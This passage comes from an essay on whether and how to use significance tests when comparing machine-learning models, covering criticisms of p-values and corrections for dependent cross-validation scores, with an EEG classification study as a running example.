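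On 500 images, the formula then gives about 34% for this pair's one-point lead. With the more favourable value of 83%, the upper quartile from the 12 tasks, it gives about 16%. The assumption makes a considerable difference, but both results are well above the 5% threshold. The calculation covers only the choice of test images, and seeds and splits would add further uncertainty.

### False alarms, missed improvements and cost

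Researchers already apply informal checks against chance, such as averaging several runs or ignoring small leads. Bouthillier and colleagues used the variation they had measured to simulate how well these checks work. Comparing one run of each algorithm gave false alarms about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the improvements large enough to matter. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a lead as large as the average published improvement kept false alarms below 5%, but missed about 90% of those improvements. The main problem was the fixed threshold, which a t-test avoids. They recommend a rule based on the probability that one model beats another, because it balanced false alarms and missed improvements better.

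Ulmer and colleagues also worry that neural networks' scores can have irregular distributions, so different summary statistics may favour different models. In an example they take from earlier work, researchers trained a part-of-speech tagging network thousands of times with two optimizers, Adam and RMSprop. Adam had a higher mean accuracy (92.24% to 91.90%) and a higher minimum, while RMSprop had a higher median (93.49% to 93.19%) and a higher maximum.

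Ulmer and colleagues recommend a test called almost stochastic order, which compares the whole distributions of two algorithms' scores. One algorithm is better in the strictest sense if its score is at least as high as the other's at every percentile. The test estimates how far the data depart from this ideal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds a margin for uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues suggest calling one algorithm better when the result is below 0.2. In their simulations, the test made no more Type I errors than the t-test and other standard tests, but it missed more real differences. They consider this a good trade-off for empirical research, although it suits a field with too many false claims better than one that overlooks useful small gains.

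The amount of training required is a more serious obstacle. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per training method to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power, and about 40 seeds for an effect of 3.2 points. They did not have the resources for either. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a measure for large language models that needs only one training run, because it uses the variation among the last few saved versions of the model. McNemar's test needs no extra training if the researchers have kept each model's answers.

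In *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, Trosten accepts that many researchers lack the resources for repeated training, but still counts the absence of significance tests among eight questionable practices. None of the ten highly cited computer-vision papers in Trosten's survey reported a test or any measure of uncertainty, including the most cited, which had more than 82,000 citations. Other researchers have used methods that famous for years, which is better evidence than a p-value in the original paper. Most new methods never get that much scrutiny, so the original comparison may be the only evidence for them.

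### What a test does not protect against

A significance test helps identify differences that might disappear if someone repeated the experiment, but an error in the design would recur in every repeat. More data would then make the p-value smaller without making the conclusion more correct.

Leakage is one such error. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers, cites a study of the popular image benchmark CIFAR-100, which found that about 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set. Removing them lowered performance by as much as 14% in relative terms. Researchers also reuse the same test sets for years, which could favour models that happen to suit those examples. Liao and colleagues report that this reuse has caused surprisingly little trouble on popular classification benchmarks.

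Weak baselines are a bigger concern. Liao and colleagues describe research on recommender systems in which well-tuned matrix factorization, an older and simpler technique, outperformed all the newer methods. In metric learning, where networks learn to judge how similar two items are, most of the apparent progress came from better underlying networks and unequal tuning effort. Once researchers controlled for these, the best methods differed marginally at most.

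Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found the same problem in language-model training. Developers had claimed that their new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer carefully, the speedup shrank as the models grew, falling to only 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Repeating the original comparisons with more seeds could have produced very small p-values for speedups that came partly from a poorly tuned AdamW.

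## The argument against significance tests

By the mid-2000s, some researchers thought that machine learning relied too heavily on significance tests. In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)*, Drummond (2006) complained that leading conferences and journals typically expected a paper's experiments to end with one. In the usual experiment, as he describes it, authors train two algorithms on datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. They apply a one-sided test to the difference in score on each dataset and declare the algorithm with more significant wins the better one. Drummond argues that this procedure does little to separate good ideas from bad ones.

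Janez Demšar reached a similar view after first promoting the tests. His 2006 guide to comparing classifiers over many datasets helped make them standard, though it mentioned statisticians who reject them. He returned to their objections in a 2008 workshop paper. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2017), which he co-wrote, argues that machine learning should abandon null-hypothesis tests.

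TransformEEG omitted a test for a narrower reason, the overlap between its training sets. The general objections would apply even if every score were independent.

### Two models are never exactly equal

The usual null hypothesis is that two models perform equally well. Drummond reports that many critics find this untenable, because any two models differ at least slightly and a large enough dataset will always reveal it. The arithmetic is simple. For N independent test cases, the test statistic is

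t = d√N

where d is the effect size, the mean paired difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Take an effect of 0.02. If the two models disagree on a tenth of the cases, this is a lead of about 0.6 percentage points in accuracy.

| Test cases | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.046 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 0.00006 |

The lead is the same in every row. A researcher who is sure that two models differ could therefore predict, without running the test, that enough data would give a significant result.

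The researcher could not predict which model would come out ahead. If the true effect is 0.02 in A's favor and the test set has 10,000 cases, A will be significantly better in about half of trials, and B in fewer than one in 20,000. So rejecting the null hypothesis is informative even when nobody believed the models were exactly equal.

Drummond anticipates part of this reply, noting that even a one-sided test can detect a lead too small to matter. But researchers can choose another null hypothesis, such as that A leads by at most one point. If A's true lead is 0.6 points, more data then makes a false rejection of that hypothesis less likely.

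The objection also matters less where data are scarce. On 500 images, the median test set size for classification in the MICCAI papers, an effect of 0.02 gives a t of only 0.45. The objection matters more for language models, which researchers can test on tens of thousands of questions. But some differences, such as the rounding errors in Kübler and colleagues' reruns of an uncompressed model, go undetected even with a large test set.

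A more practical worry is that a large test set will also make differences caused by small faults in the experiment significant. Drummond already complained in 2006 about weak baselines, which authors left on default settings while carefully tuning their own algorithm.

### What a p-value leaves out

The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values warns against two common misreadings. A p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, and it does not measure the size or importance of an effect.

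The second point follows from the formula for t. If two models disagree on a tenth of the cases, a lead of 6.3 points on 100 cases gives a t of 2, and so does a lead of 0.063 points on a million cases. Both have a p-value of about 0.046, but only the larger lead would interest most users. The easy remedy is to report the lead as well. Drummond goes further and recommends confidence intervals instead of tests, because a lead in a table comes with no indication of its precision.

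The first misreading is harder to correct. *Using p-values for the comparison of classifiers* makes the point strongly: the survey warns that even very small p-values can drastically overstate the evidence against the null hypothesis. One way to see this is through the Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Under fairly general conditions, the Bayes factor against the null hypothesis is at most

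1 / (−e · p · ln p)

for p-values below about 0.37. A p-value of 0.05 gives at most 2.5, and a p-value of 0.01 gives at most 8. Someone who considered the null hypothesis as likely as not before the experiment should still give it a probability of at least 29% after seeing a p-value of 0.05.

In a large sample, a statistically significant result can be evidence for the null hypothesis of exact equality. Suppose the alternative is that true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. An observed effect of 0.2 on 100 cases and one of 0.02 on 10,000 cases both give a t of 2 and the same p-value. On 100 cases, the result is 2.2 times as probable under the alternative as under the null. On 10,000 cases, it is 2.7 times as probable under the null, because an effect of 0.02 is tiny compared with the effects expected under the alternative. Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys–Lindley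 paradox.

The paradox depends on exact equality having a serious chance of being true, which the previous objection denies, so a critic can't fully maintain both objections. If two models always differ, the remaining question is which is better, and the p-value is easier to defend for that purpose. When every size of difference is equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the lower-scoring model is really the better one equals the one-sided p-value, which is 0.023 for a t of 2. But most new methods change performance only a little, so a more realistic starting assumption would give a higher probability of error.

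Another objection in the same survey is that a p-value depends on what the experimenter intended to do. Suppose A beats B on six datasets and loses on the seventh. If the researcher planned to use seven datasets, the one-sided p-value is the chance that A would win at least six of them if each were a fair coin toss, which is 8/128 or 0.063. If the plan was to stop at the first loss, the p-value is the chance that A would win the first six, which is 1/64 or 0.016. The same results are therefore significant at the 0.05 level only under the second plan.

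Critics think this shows that the p-value is less objective than it looks. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks the p-value needs to depend on the researchers' choices. *P-value thresholds* (Mayo, 2019) quotes the 2016 statement's requirement that readers know how many analyses the researchers ran and how they chose which to report. These choices affect how often a procedure misleads, so a measure that ignored them would miss the effect of trying many analyses and keeping the best. I think Mayo is right, although this means that a p-value from an undocumented search through datasets has no clear meaning.

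### How often a significant result would replicate

A p-value cannot give the probability that a result would be significant again if someone repeated the experiment, because that probability depends on the true effect and on the size of the new study. Many readers still assume that a significant result would probably replicate, which Drummond lists among the standard misinterpretations.

In *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, Berrar (2024) derives formulas for the probability that a significant result will be significant again if the experiment is repeated. The formulas cover two common designs, comparing two classifiers over several datasets and comparing them by cross-validation on a single dataset. The simulations show that a p-value just below 0.05 is a poor reason to expect a second significant result.

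A significant result may not be significant when the experiment is repeated. Suppose the true effect is exactly the one observed, and the first p-value was just under 0.05. A repeat of the same size then has roughly a 50% chance of being significant, because its effect is about equally likely to be larger or smaller than the first. The chance is about 73% if the first p-value was 0.01 and 91% if it was 0.001. These figures are too high for published results, because selecting significant results tends to select overestimates of the effect.

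A significant result can have the right direction even if a replication fails to reach significance. In *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism*, van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) assembled results from medicine, economics, psychology and other fields and adjusted them for publication bias. In every dataset, statistical significance alone implied a high probability that the effect had the right direction, though not a high probability of successful replication. Their data come from outside machine learning, where weak baselines and reused test sets might change the pattern. Still, direction matters most for a ranking, because a ranking is a claim about which model is better.

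### Fixed thresholds and low power

Drummond attributes part of the confusion about significance tests to their origins in two different methods. Ronald Fisher used the p-value to judge the evidence against a single hypothesis. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed rules for choosing between two hypotheses while limiting error rates. Researchers now usually calculate a p-value as Fisher did and then use it to make a yes-or-no decision.

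A single test item can change that decision. In the earlier example, with 100 disagreements among 1,000 test items, the exact p-value was 0.057, which is "not significant". If B had missed one more item that A got right, the p-value would have been 0.046, which is "significant", although the evidence would have barely changed.

In 2019, Ronald Wasserstein, the American Statistical Association's executive director, and two co-editors urged researchers to stop using the phrase "statistically significant". They also opposed using any threshold to decide which results to present or highlight. More than 800 people signed a commentary in *Nature* with a similar position.

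Mayo replies that the misuse of thresholds is a bad reason to remove them. If no result could count against a claim, the experiment has not tested it. She cites an argument by the medical researcher John Ioannidis about investigators who get a p-value of 0.09. Without a threshold, they could announce an important finding instead of having to manipulate the analysis or talk up a "trend". Anyone who objects that 0.09 is too high is applying a threshold of their own. Mayo wants researchers to set a threshold for each study in advance, based on how serious the possible errors would be, and to report the exact p-value too. She does not defend using 0.05 for every study.

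A significance threshold does the most harm when researchers read "not significant" as "equal". Suppose model A is truly two points more accurate than model B, and their predictions differ on a tenth of the images. With 500 test images, the power is about 29%, so about seven in ten such studies would find no significant difference. Raising the power to 80% would take about 2,000 images.

A test that misses real differences is especially convenient for researchers who hope to find none, such as those trying to show that a compressed model is as good as the original. With 100 test cases, the test would fail to find a significant difference about 90% of the time even if compression had really lowered the model's score by two points. A smaller test set would make it even easier to claim that compression did no harm.

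Mayo points out that Neyman had already addressed this error. He took "do not reject" to mean only that the test had found no evidence against the hypothesis, and he developed power analysis to show which differences a study could have detected. A non-significant result is evidence against a two-point lead only if the study had a high chance of detecting such a lead. This remedy comes from the theory of testing itself, and power cannot be defined without a threshold for rejection. The weakness of the remedy is that researchers must do an extra calculation to avoid misreading the result.

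### Benchmark datasets are not a random sample

A test that treats datasets as a random sample of tasks assumes they were drawn from some population. Drummond doubts that the UCI repository is a random sample of the world, or that the cases within each dataset are. The repository's Splice dataset, which concerns sites in DNA sequences, has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but the ratio in real DNA is more like 1 to 20. Two datasets of credit applications have very different approval rates, probably because their compilers collected the data differently.

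A test set with an unrealistic class ratio can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A recognises 95% of positive cases and 90% of negative ones, while model B recognises 85% and 97%. On balanced data, A has an accuracy of 92.5% and B has 91%. With 20 negatives for every positive, A has 90.2% and B has 96.4%. A larger balanced test set would give a smaller p-value in favour of A, even though B would be the better choice for anyone who needed high accuracy on the real sequences.

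Drummond (2008), in *Finding a Balance between Anarchy and Orthodoxy*, compares evaluation on standard benchmarks with medical studies that rely on old patient records. Researchers had no control over data collection, and the histories of the benchmarks are almost completely unknown. He concludes that without random sampling, any statistical guarantees are "questionable at best".

One reply is that part of the randomness in an experiment is real, because researchers create it when they randomly choose seeds and assign people to folds. A properly designed test can therefore support a claim about how new seeds or splits would change a ranking on the same data. Extending that claim to other datasets requires an assumption about how they resemble the ones used in the experiment.

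Drummond and Japkowicz (2010) disagreed on some points, so *Warning* presents a second reply as part of a debate between two positions. The "Revision" position, which would keep and improve existing practice, holds that most UCI datasets come from real applications and that the collection keeps growing. An algorithm that does well on 30 varied datasets is hard to dismiss as merely suited to the repository. This is a sensible argument for taking such results seriously, but it depends on judging how varied the datasets are, and a p-value does not help with that.

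The opposing position, "Reform", recommends more use of artificial data. A researcher could generate unlimited amounts of data based on a real dataset, but with more noise or rarer classes, so that chance in the choice of cases would no longer matter. The researcher would then know which model was better on the artificial data, but would still have to argue that real data behave similarly.

TransformEEG has the same difficulty. Its four datasets include 60 healthy young adults, and no clinic that diagnoses Parkinson's disease sees such a mixture of people. Even a flawless significance test on the 100 splits would have applied only to this mixture, and a clinic would still have to judge how closely its own patients resemble it.

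### Testing as a ritual

Drummond's broadest complaint is that compulsory tests influence which research gets published and pursued. He writes that journals and conferences published marginal improvements seemingly because they were significant, and rejected novel ideas that came without a test. Demands for numbers also discouraged work on qualities that are hard to measure. Early machine-learning researchers cared a great deal about whether people could understand a classifier, and Drummond attributes the later decline in interest at least partly to having no way to measure how understandable a classifier is.

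Drummond and Japkowicz call the standard procedure a ritual, meaning that researchers follow fixed rules without clearly understanding them. Researchers ran cross-validation on many UCI datasets, applied a t-test and counted the wins, losses and draws. Readers and reviewers then trusted the conclusions because the authors had followed the steps. The Reform position holds that experiments should also explore ideas and look for regularities, and that few of them need to test a hypothesis. Its example is version spaces, a 1977 account of learning as a search through possible hypotheses. That work probably had less thorough validation than later algorithms, but it gave the field a useful way of thinking.

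Supporters of the Revision position reply that careful testing saves other people's time. If every idea appeared equally promising, researchers would spend months programming methods that had no chance of working. These supporters accept that many researchers apply tests blindly, and propose to teach them more statistics. Drummond (2008) worries that better training might simply add "further layers of statistical sophistry".

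He also says there that sampling variation is "the least of our worries". The measurements by Bouthillier and colleagues, made more than a decade later, count against this. Leakage and weak baselines may well be worse problems, but chance variation as large as a typical published improvement deserves attention too.

The ritual objection also rests on an outdated premise, that researchers feel obliged to include significance tests. Few papers at the 2023 MICCAI conference used one. If the field has a ritual today, it is putting the best score in a table in bold, which draws attention to small gains as effectively as the tests Drummond disliked. He also criticized the reliance on single scores and benchmark datasets just as strongly.

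The critics have never agreed on a replacement. Researchers at a 2008 workshop on evaluation concluded that the field should substantially change its methods but disagreed about the direction, according to the call for papers for the 2009 workshop at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

### Progress on benchmarks with little formal statistics

The success of machine learning would be hard to explain if untested rankings were as unreliable as the argument for testing suggests. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, argues that benchmarks drove much of the field's progress even though researchers reused the same test sets for years, against textbook advice. He trusts the rankings more than the scores because the order of the models has often held up better on new test data than their accuracies have.

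Large test sets and large gains are a major reason why researchers report model comparisons without significance tests. In the 2012 competition on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the winning neural network had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's five guesses. The test set had 100,000 images, so even without pairing the results, the standard error of the difference is about 0.18 percentage points, and the winner's lead of 10.9 points was about 60 times that.

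Smaller gains could also exceed sampling error on a test set of that size. At the winner's level of accuracy, a one-point lead would be about six standard errors on 100,000 images, but less than half a standard error on 500. ImageNet's history therefore gives little reason to trust a one-point lead in medical imaging, or TransformEEG's lead of 0.73 points on 290 people.

These standard errors cover only the choice of test images, so a different training run could still have changed a close ranking. Other researchers protected the field as a whole by trying the winning methods, keeping those that worked and dropping the rest. A field can make progress this way even if many of its claims are false, as the failed replications of transformer variants and optimizers suggest some were. But this filtering takes time and computing power, and it is slow where few groups have the data to repeat a study.

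### What the objections imply for an untested ranking

Most of the critics do not recommend leaving out inference. Drummond wants confidence intervals as a first step, and Benavoli and colleagues want Bayesian analysis, a recommendation that Williams follows. Models always differ a little, and a p-value mixes the size of a difference with the precision of its estimate. Both are good reasons to estimate the size of a lead and its uncertainty rather than give a bare ranking, which omits the uncertainty.

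A p-value is not the probability that an improvement is real, but that is also a poor reason to report no inference. Suppose researchers propose 100 new methods, of which 10 are better than the baseline and 90 make no difference. A one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate and 50% power would flag about five of the real improvements and four or five of the others. Nearly half of its positive results would be false, far more than the 5% many readers would expect. But if the researchers announced every method that scored higher than the baseline, they would announce nine or ten of the real improvements and about 45 of the others, so more than 80% of their claims would be false. Announcing every higher score misses fewer real improvements, but this is an advantage only if someone else will check the candidates.

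Dropping the significance threshold would not end yes-or-no verdicts. Setting the highest score in bold also declares a winner, however small its lead, and a single test case can change which model that is. The low power of significance tests does not justify this practice, because the small test sets that cause tests to miss real differences also let models win by chance.

The objection that significance tests are a ritual comes closest to justifying a paper with no statistical inference. A researcher who presents a new idea and shows how it behaves, without claiming that it outperforms other methods, has little use for a test. Reviewers who reject such a paper for lacking one are applying a rule without asking what it is for. The objection no longer justifies omitting a test once the researcher claims in the abstract that the model outperforms the state of the art. Drummond himself quotes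 the view that tests may be most useful as a safeguard against reading too much into apparently large effects in small samples, and many comparisons of EEG networks report effects of this kind.

The doubt about benchmark datasets applies equally to a p-value and a bare ranking. Both describe the datasets the researchers had, and applying either to other data requires an assumption about how similar those data are. A confidence interval or a Bayesian probability would need the same assumption. When Del Pup and colleagues used only two of their four datasets, TransformEEG fell from first place to fifth. They had reported the ranking without a significance test, but adding one would not have made it more stable.

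## Dependence between cross-validation folds

Del Pup and colleagues justified leaving out a significance test with a version of an argument that anyone who uses cross-validation could make. Scores from different folds depend on one another, but ordinary significance tests assume independent scores. According to the argument, no suitable test exists for dependent scores, so researchers should not report one.

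The first two steps are correct, but the third is too strong. Tests for dependent scores exist, and in simulations their false-alarm rate stays close to the intended level. Their main weakness is that they miss most real differences when the dataset is small.

### How dependence misleads an ordinary test

In ten-fold cross-validation the training sets overlap, and each test fold also serves as training data in the other nine rounds. Dietterich shows how this can link the scores, using nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new case the label of the most similar training case. Suppose a dataset has a large cluster of cases from one class and a small cluster from another, and a researcher divides it into two folds. If the small cluster falls entirely into one fold, both scores suffer, because one predictor is trained without the small cluster and the other can give that cluster's label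 to cases from the large one. If the small cluster is divided evenly, both scores improve.

Dietterich also used a letter-recognition task to check for this dependence, with two algorithms that he had made equally accurate. The differences between their error rates on two folds of the same ten-fold cross-validation were significantly correlated, but differences from cross-validations on separate datasets were not.

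The effect on a test follows from the variance of a mean. Suppose J scores each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by J² gives

Var(mean) = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]

If the scores are independent, ρ is zero and the variance of their mean is σ²/J, which shrinks towards zero as J grows. If ρ is positive, this variance never falls below ρσ², however many scores the researcher collects.

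The ordinary formula ignores ρ and also uses an estimate of σ² that is too low. If a dataset happens to suit algorithm A, A's lead rises in every fold, which adds nothing to the spread between folds. Nadeau and Bengio's *Inference for the Generalization Error* points out that the sample variance s² therefore has an expected value of only (1 − ρ)σ². With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1, the mean has a variance of 0.19σ², but the ordinary estimate, s²/J, averages 0.09σ².

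The table shows how often a t-test at the 5% level would then give a significant result for two equally good algorithms, assuming the differences in their scores are normally distributed and equally correlated.

| Correlation between scores | False alarms with 10 scores | False alarms with 100 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 43% |
| 0.10 | 15% | 57% |

A correlation of 0.05 between scores would be hard to see in a plot, but it doubles the rate of false positives in an ordinary significance test on ten scores and makes the test useless on 100. Del Pup and colleagues were therefore right not to run one on their 100 scores.

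### Dietterich's false-alarm rates and the 5×2 test

To measure false alarms with real algorithms, Dietterich needed two that were equally accurate. He took a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier and handicapped the better one on each of three tasks until their average accuracies matched. He then drew many small datasets from each task, ran several tests on each dataset and counted how often the tests gave a significant result.

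The t-test on ten-fold cross-validation had a Type I error rate of up to twice the 5% target, about what a correlation of 0.05 would produce. A t-test on repeated random splits had a far higher rate in an earlier simulation. Both the training sets and the test sets overlap in that design, and adding more splits made Type I errors more frequent, as the formula predicts. Dietterich concluded that nobody should use that test.

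He designed a replacement, the 5×2 cross-validated t-test. The researcher divides the data in half at random, trains both algorithms on each half, tests them on the other half, and repeats this five times with new divisions. Each repetition i gives two differences in error rate and a variance s_i² calculated from them. The statistic is

t = d₁ / √[(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)/5]

where d₁ is the first difference from the first repetition. Dietterich used a single difference because he had traced the excessive t values mainly to the mean over the folds, which was occasionally a very poor estimate. He compares the statistic with a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

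The derivation assumes that the two differences in each repetition are independent, that the five variances are independent, and that the numerator is independent of the denominator. Dietterich acknowledges that the first two assumptions are false and that he cannot prove the third. In his experiments on real data, the test still had an acceptable Type I error rate. He calls all the tests he studied approximate and heuristic, and he recommends this one for algorithms that a researcher can feasibly run ten times.

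The choice of d₁ is a weak point, because listing the same five repetitions in a different order can change the result. Alpaydin (1999) noticed this problem in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test* and proposed a version that combines several of the statistics. In his simulations, it had fewer false alarms and more power.

Both versions train the algorithms on only half the data, so their results apply to the full dataset only if the difference between the algorithms changes little with training set size. That is doubtful for TransformEEG, which ranked much lower on a smaller sample. A 5×2 test would have trained each network on about 145 people.

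### What Bengio and Grandvalet proved

The best theoretical support for the claim that no suitable test exists comes from Bengio and Grandvalet, in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*. They consider one run of k-fold cross-validation on n cases, with m cases in each fold. Each case gives one error, or one difference in error if the researcher is comparing two algorithms. The variance of the average error depends on three quantities:

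Var(mean) = [σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ] / n

Here σ² is the variance of a single error, ω is the covariance between two errors in the same test fold (which come from the same predictor), and γ is the covariance between two errors in different folds.

An unbiased estimator gives the right answer on average. Bengio and Grandvalet show that an unbiased estimator of the variance of the cross-validation estimate would have to be a weighted sum of products of pairs of errors. The average product of two errors is their covariance plus μ², where μ is the true mean error. To match the variance formula, the total weights on the three kinds of product must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. These add up to 1, so the weighted sum also includes an unwanted μ² on average. Removing it would require the weights to add up to 0 instead, so no unbiased estimator exists.

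A single cross-validation run gives only one value of the overall mean, and nobody can estimate a variance from one value without further assumptions. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds doesn't solve this problem, because the new folds are drawn from the same cases.

The theorem shows that no formula can use the errors from one k-fold run to estimate the variance of their mean without bias for every possible source of data. Formulas that are nearly unbiased for a particular kind of data are still possible, as are formulas that deliberately overestimate the variance. An overestimate is enough for a valid test because it keeps the false-alarm rate below the stated rate. Bengio and Grandvalet also note that an unbiased estimate exists when a researcher has several independent training and test sets, since γ is then known to be zero.

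Still, they found no general limit on the size of the bias, because γ can take a wide range of values. They also ran ten-fold cross-validation on simulated data, fitting a linear model with 30 inputs. When the data contained outliers, γ contributed about as much to the variance as σ² did, even with 20 training cases per input. Without outliers, γ mattered mostly in small samples. A test for cross-validated scores can therefore work well on typical data, but nobody can guarantee its error rate for all data.

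### Nadeau and Bengio's correction

Nadeau and Bengio had already proposed a practical test. If ρ were known, multiplying the sample variance s² by

1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)

would give an unbiased estimate of the variance of the mean. The ordinary t-test uses only the first term. Since ρ is unknown, they substitute the share of the data in the test set, n₂/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the training and test sets. The second term then becomes n₂/n₁, and the test statistic is

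t = mean difference / √[(1/J + n₂/n₁) s²]

with J − 1 degrees of freedom. In ten-fold cross-validation, n₂/n₁ is 1/9, so the factor rises from 0.100 to 0.211.

Suppose algorithms A and B have these differences in accuracy over ten folds, in percentage points:

3, −1, 2, 4, 0, 2, −1, 3, 2, 1

The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.72.

| | Ordinary t-test | Corrected t-test |
|---|---|---|
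| Factor | 1/10 = 0.100 | 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.211 |
| Standard error | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| t | 2.76 | 1.90 |
| p-value | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 95% interval | 0.3 to 2.7 | −0.3 to 3.3 |

With 9 degrees of freedom, significance at the 5% level requires a t of at least 2.26, so the lead is significant only without the correction. The corrected interval is more useful than the test result because it shows that A could plausibly be about three points better than B or very slightly worse. A ρ of about 0.05 would be enough to overturn the ordinary result, so anyone who calls the lead significant is assuming that the folds are almost uncorrelated.

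Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on 500 samples of 300 letters, again using a decision tree and a handicapped nearest-neighbour classifier. The target false-positive rate was 10%. The uncorrected tests exceeded it, especially the t-test on repeated random splits. The corrected test's rate was usually close to or slightly below the target when each split used nine-tenths of the data for training. The corrected test also had more power than the 5×2 test, even in a version that discarded 40% of the data.

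The value that the correction substitutes for ρ would be exact if the error on a case depended only on the case and the size of the training set, not on which cases were in the training set. The scores from two random splits would then be correlated only because some cases appear in both test sets. If an algorithm is sensitive to its training cases, the true correlation can be higher, and the corrected test will then still produce too many false positives.

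The derivation also assumes independent random splits. In k-fold cross-validation the test sets never overlap, so by the same reasoning the scores would be uncorrelated and need no correction. Using n₂/n₁ for k-fold cross-validation is a rule of thumb that happens to allow for the overlap between training sets. The t distribution requires the differences to be roughly normal, which they can be even when the scores are not.

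The correction applies to comparisons of two algorithms trained and tested on the same splits, so it suits the TransformEEG comparison but not Del Pup and colleagues' earlier comparison of validation schemes. A Bayesian correlated t-test can use the same estimate of ρ.

A new random partition into folds can also change the outcome of a significance test. Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, say that a test has low replicability if its outcome depends strongly on the partition. Repeating the cross-validation and averaging makes the result less dependent on any single partition. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), a study that predicts cognition from brain data, cites their recommendation to combine repeated k-fold cross-validation with the corrected t-test. It reports the ordinary and corrected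 p-values side by side, so readers can see which conclusions depend on assuming independence. This requires no extra training, and other researchers could easily do the same.

### One hundred nested scores

TransformEEG has 100 scores per architecture, but only ten different test groups. Two scores from the same group come from networks tested on exactly the same people, so their correlation is probably much higher than that of two scores from different groups. Let the correlation be ρ₁ within a group and ρ₂ between groups. Each score shares its test group with 9 others and differs in test group from the remaining 90, so the variance of the mean is

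Var(mean) = σ² (1 + 9ρ₁ + 90ρ₂) / 100

If ρ₁ were 0.5 and ρ₂ were 0.05, the bracket would equal 10, and the 100 scores would carry as much information as ten independent ones. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlations for TransformEEG. The model's only low score came on a group where its other nine networks did better, which suggests that ρ₁ is well below 1. But ρ₂ has ten times as much weight in the formula, so even a small value matters.

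Nadeau and Bengio's correction assumes that every pair of scores has the same correlation, so it is only a heuristic for nested scores. If the validation people are counted as training data, the test set is one-ninth the size of the training set, and the correction factor is 1/100 + 1/9, or 0.121. This treats the 100 scores as equivalent to about eight independent ones. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* describes the same effect in repeated cross-validation, where extra repeats add almost no information and the effective number of scores falls towards k − 1.

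The difference is large enough to reverse a conclusion. Suppose TransformEEG led ShallowNet by a mean of 0.73 points over the 100 splits, and the paired differences had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The ordinary test would give a t of 2.09 and a significant result, while the corrected test would give a t of 0.60. (The actual lead of 0.73 points is between medians, and the published results do not include the paired differences.)

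A simpler approach is to average the ten scores for each test group and apply the ten-fold correction to the resulting ten paired differences per comparison. This is still approximate, but it avoids treating ten networks tested on the same 29 people as ten separate tests. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, warns that the correction "does not create independent data".

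The guide also describes permutation tests, which shuffle the labels (here, the diagnoses) and repeat the whole procedure many times. These tests require weaker assumptions, but they show whether a model does better than chance, not whether it does better than another model. The researchers would also have to retrain all 100 networks for every shuffle.

### Comparing people instead of folds

Another option is to use people as the unit of analysis. In the TransformEEG study, each person belongs to only one outer test group, so ten networks of each architecture classify that person's recordings. A researcher could average each architecture's ten accuracies for each person, subtract one architecture's average from the other's, and test the 290 differences. These differences are much closer to independent than the fold scores are, because each comes from a different person.

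Suppose architecture A does better on 160 people, B does better on 120, and they tie on 10. A sign test that ignores the ties gives a z of (40 − 1)/√280 = 2.33 and a p-value of 0.02. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which removes one of Del Pup and colleagues' objections.

The test treats the trained networks as fixed, so it estimates how the comparison would change with new people but leaves out how it would change if someone trained the architectures on another 290 people. In Bengio and Grandvalet's formula, this amounts to keeping σ² and dropping ω and γ.

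Small covariances can matter because there are so many pairs. Each person shares a test group with 28 others and is in a different group from 261. If the correlation were 0.01 within groups and 0.002 between them, the true variance would be 1 + 0.28 + 0.52 = 1.8 times the variance the test assumes. The z in the example would fall to about 1.74, and the p-value would rise to 0.08.

McNemar's test has the same limitation, yet its false-alarm rate did not exceed the target in any of Dietterich's experiments. He used a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, however, and neural networks also vary with the seed, as TransformEEG did. A per-person test is therefore good evidence about the trained networks and weaker evidence about the architectures, though it would still give readers more information than a ranking alone.

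### Paired tests in a 2026 study of EEG models

Some EEG researchers run significance tests on overlapping folds. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) compared six EEG foundation models, networks that learn from large collections of unlabelled recordings before researchers adapt them to a task. The baseline was EEGNet, a small network trained from scratch. They used ten datasets with ten subject-wise folds each, and compared each model's average with EEGNet's using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. The test used 100 pairs, one for each fold of each dataset.

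Širca and colleagues acknowledge that the training sets overlap. They justify using the Wilcoxon test by pointing out that both models in each pair were evaluated on the same people. That is a good reason to use a paired test, but the Wilcoxon test also assumes that the differences between paired models are independent across folds, and evaluating both models on the same people does not make them independent.

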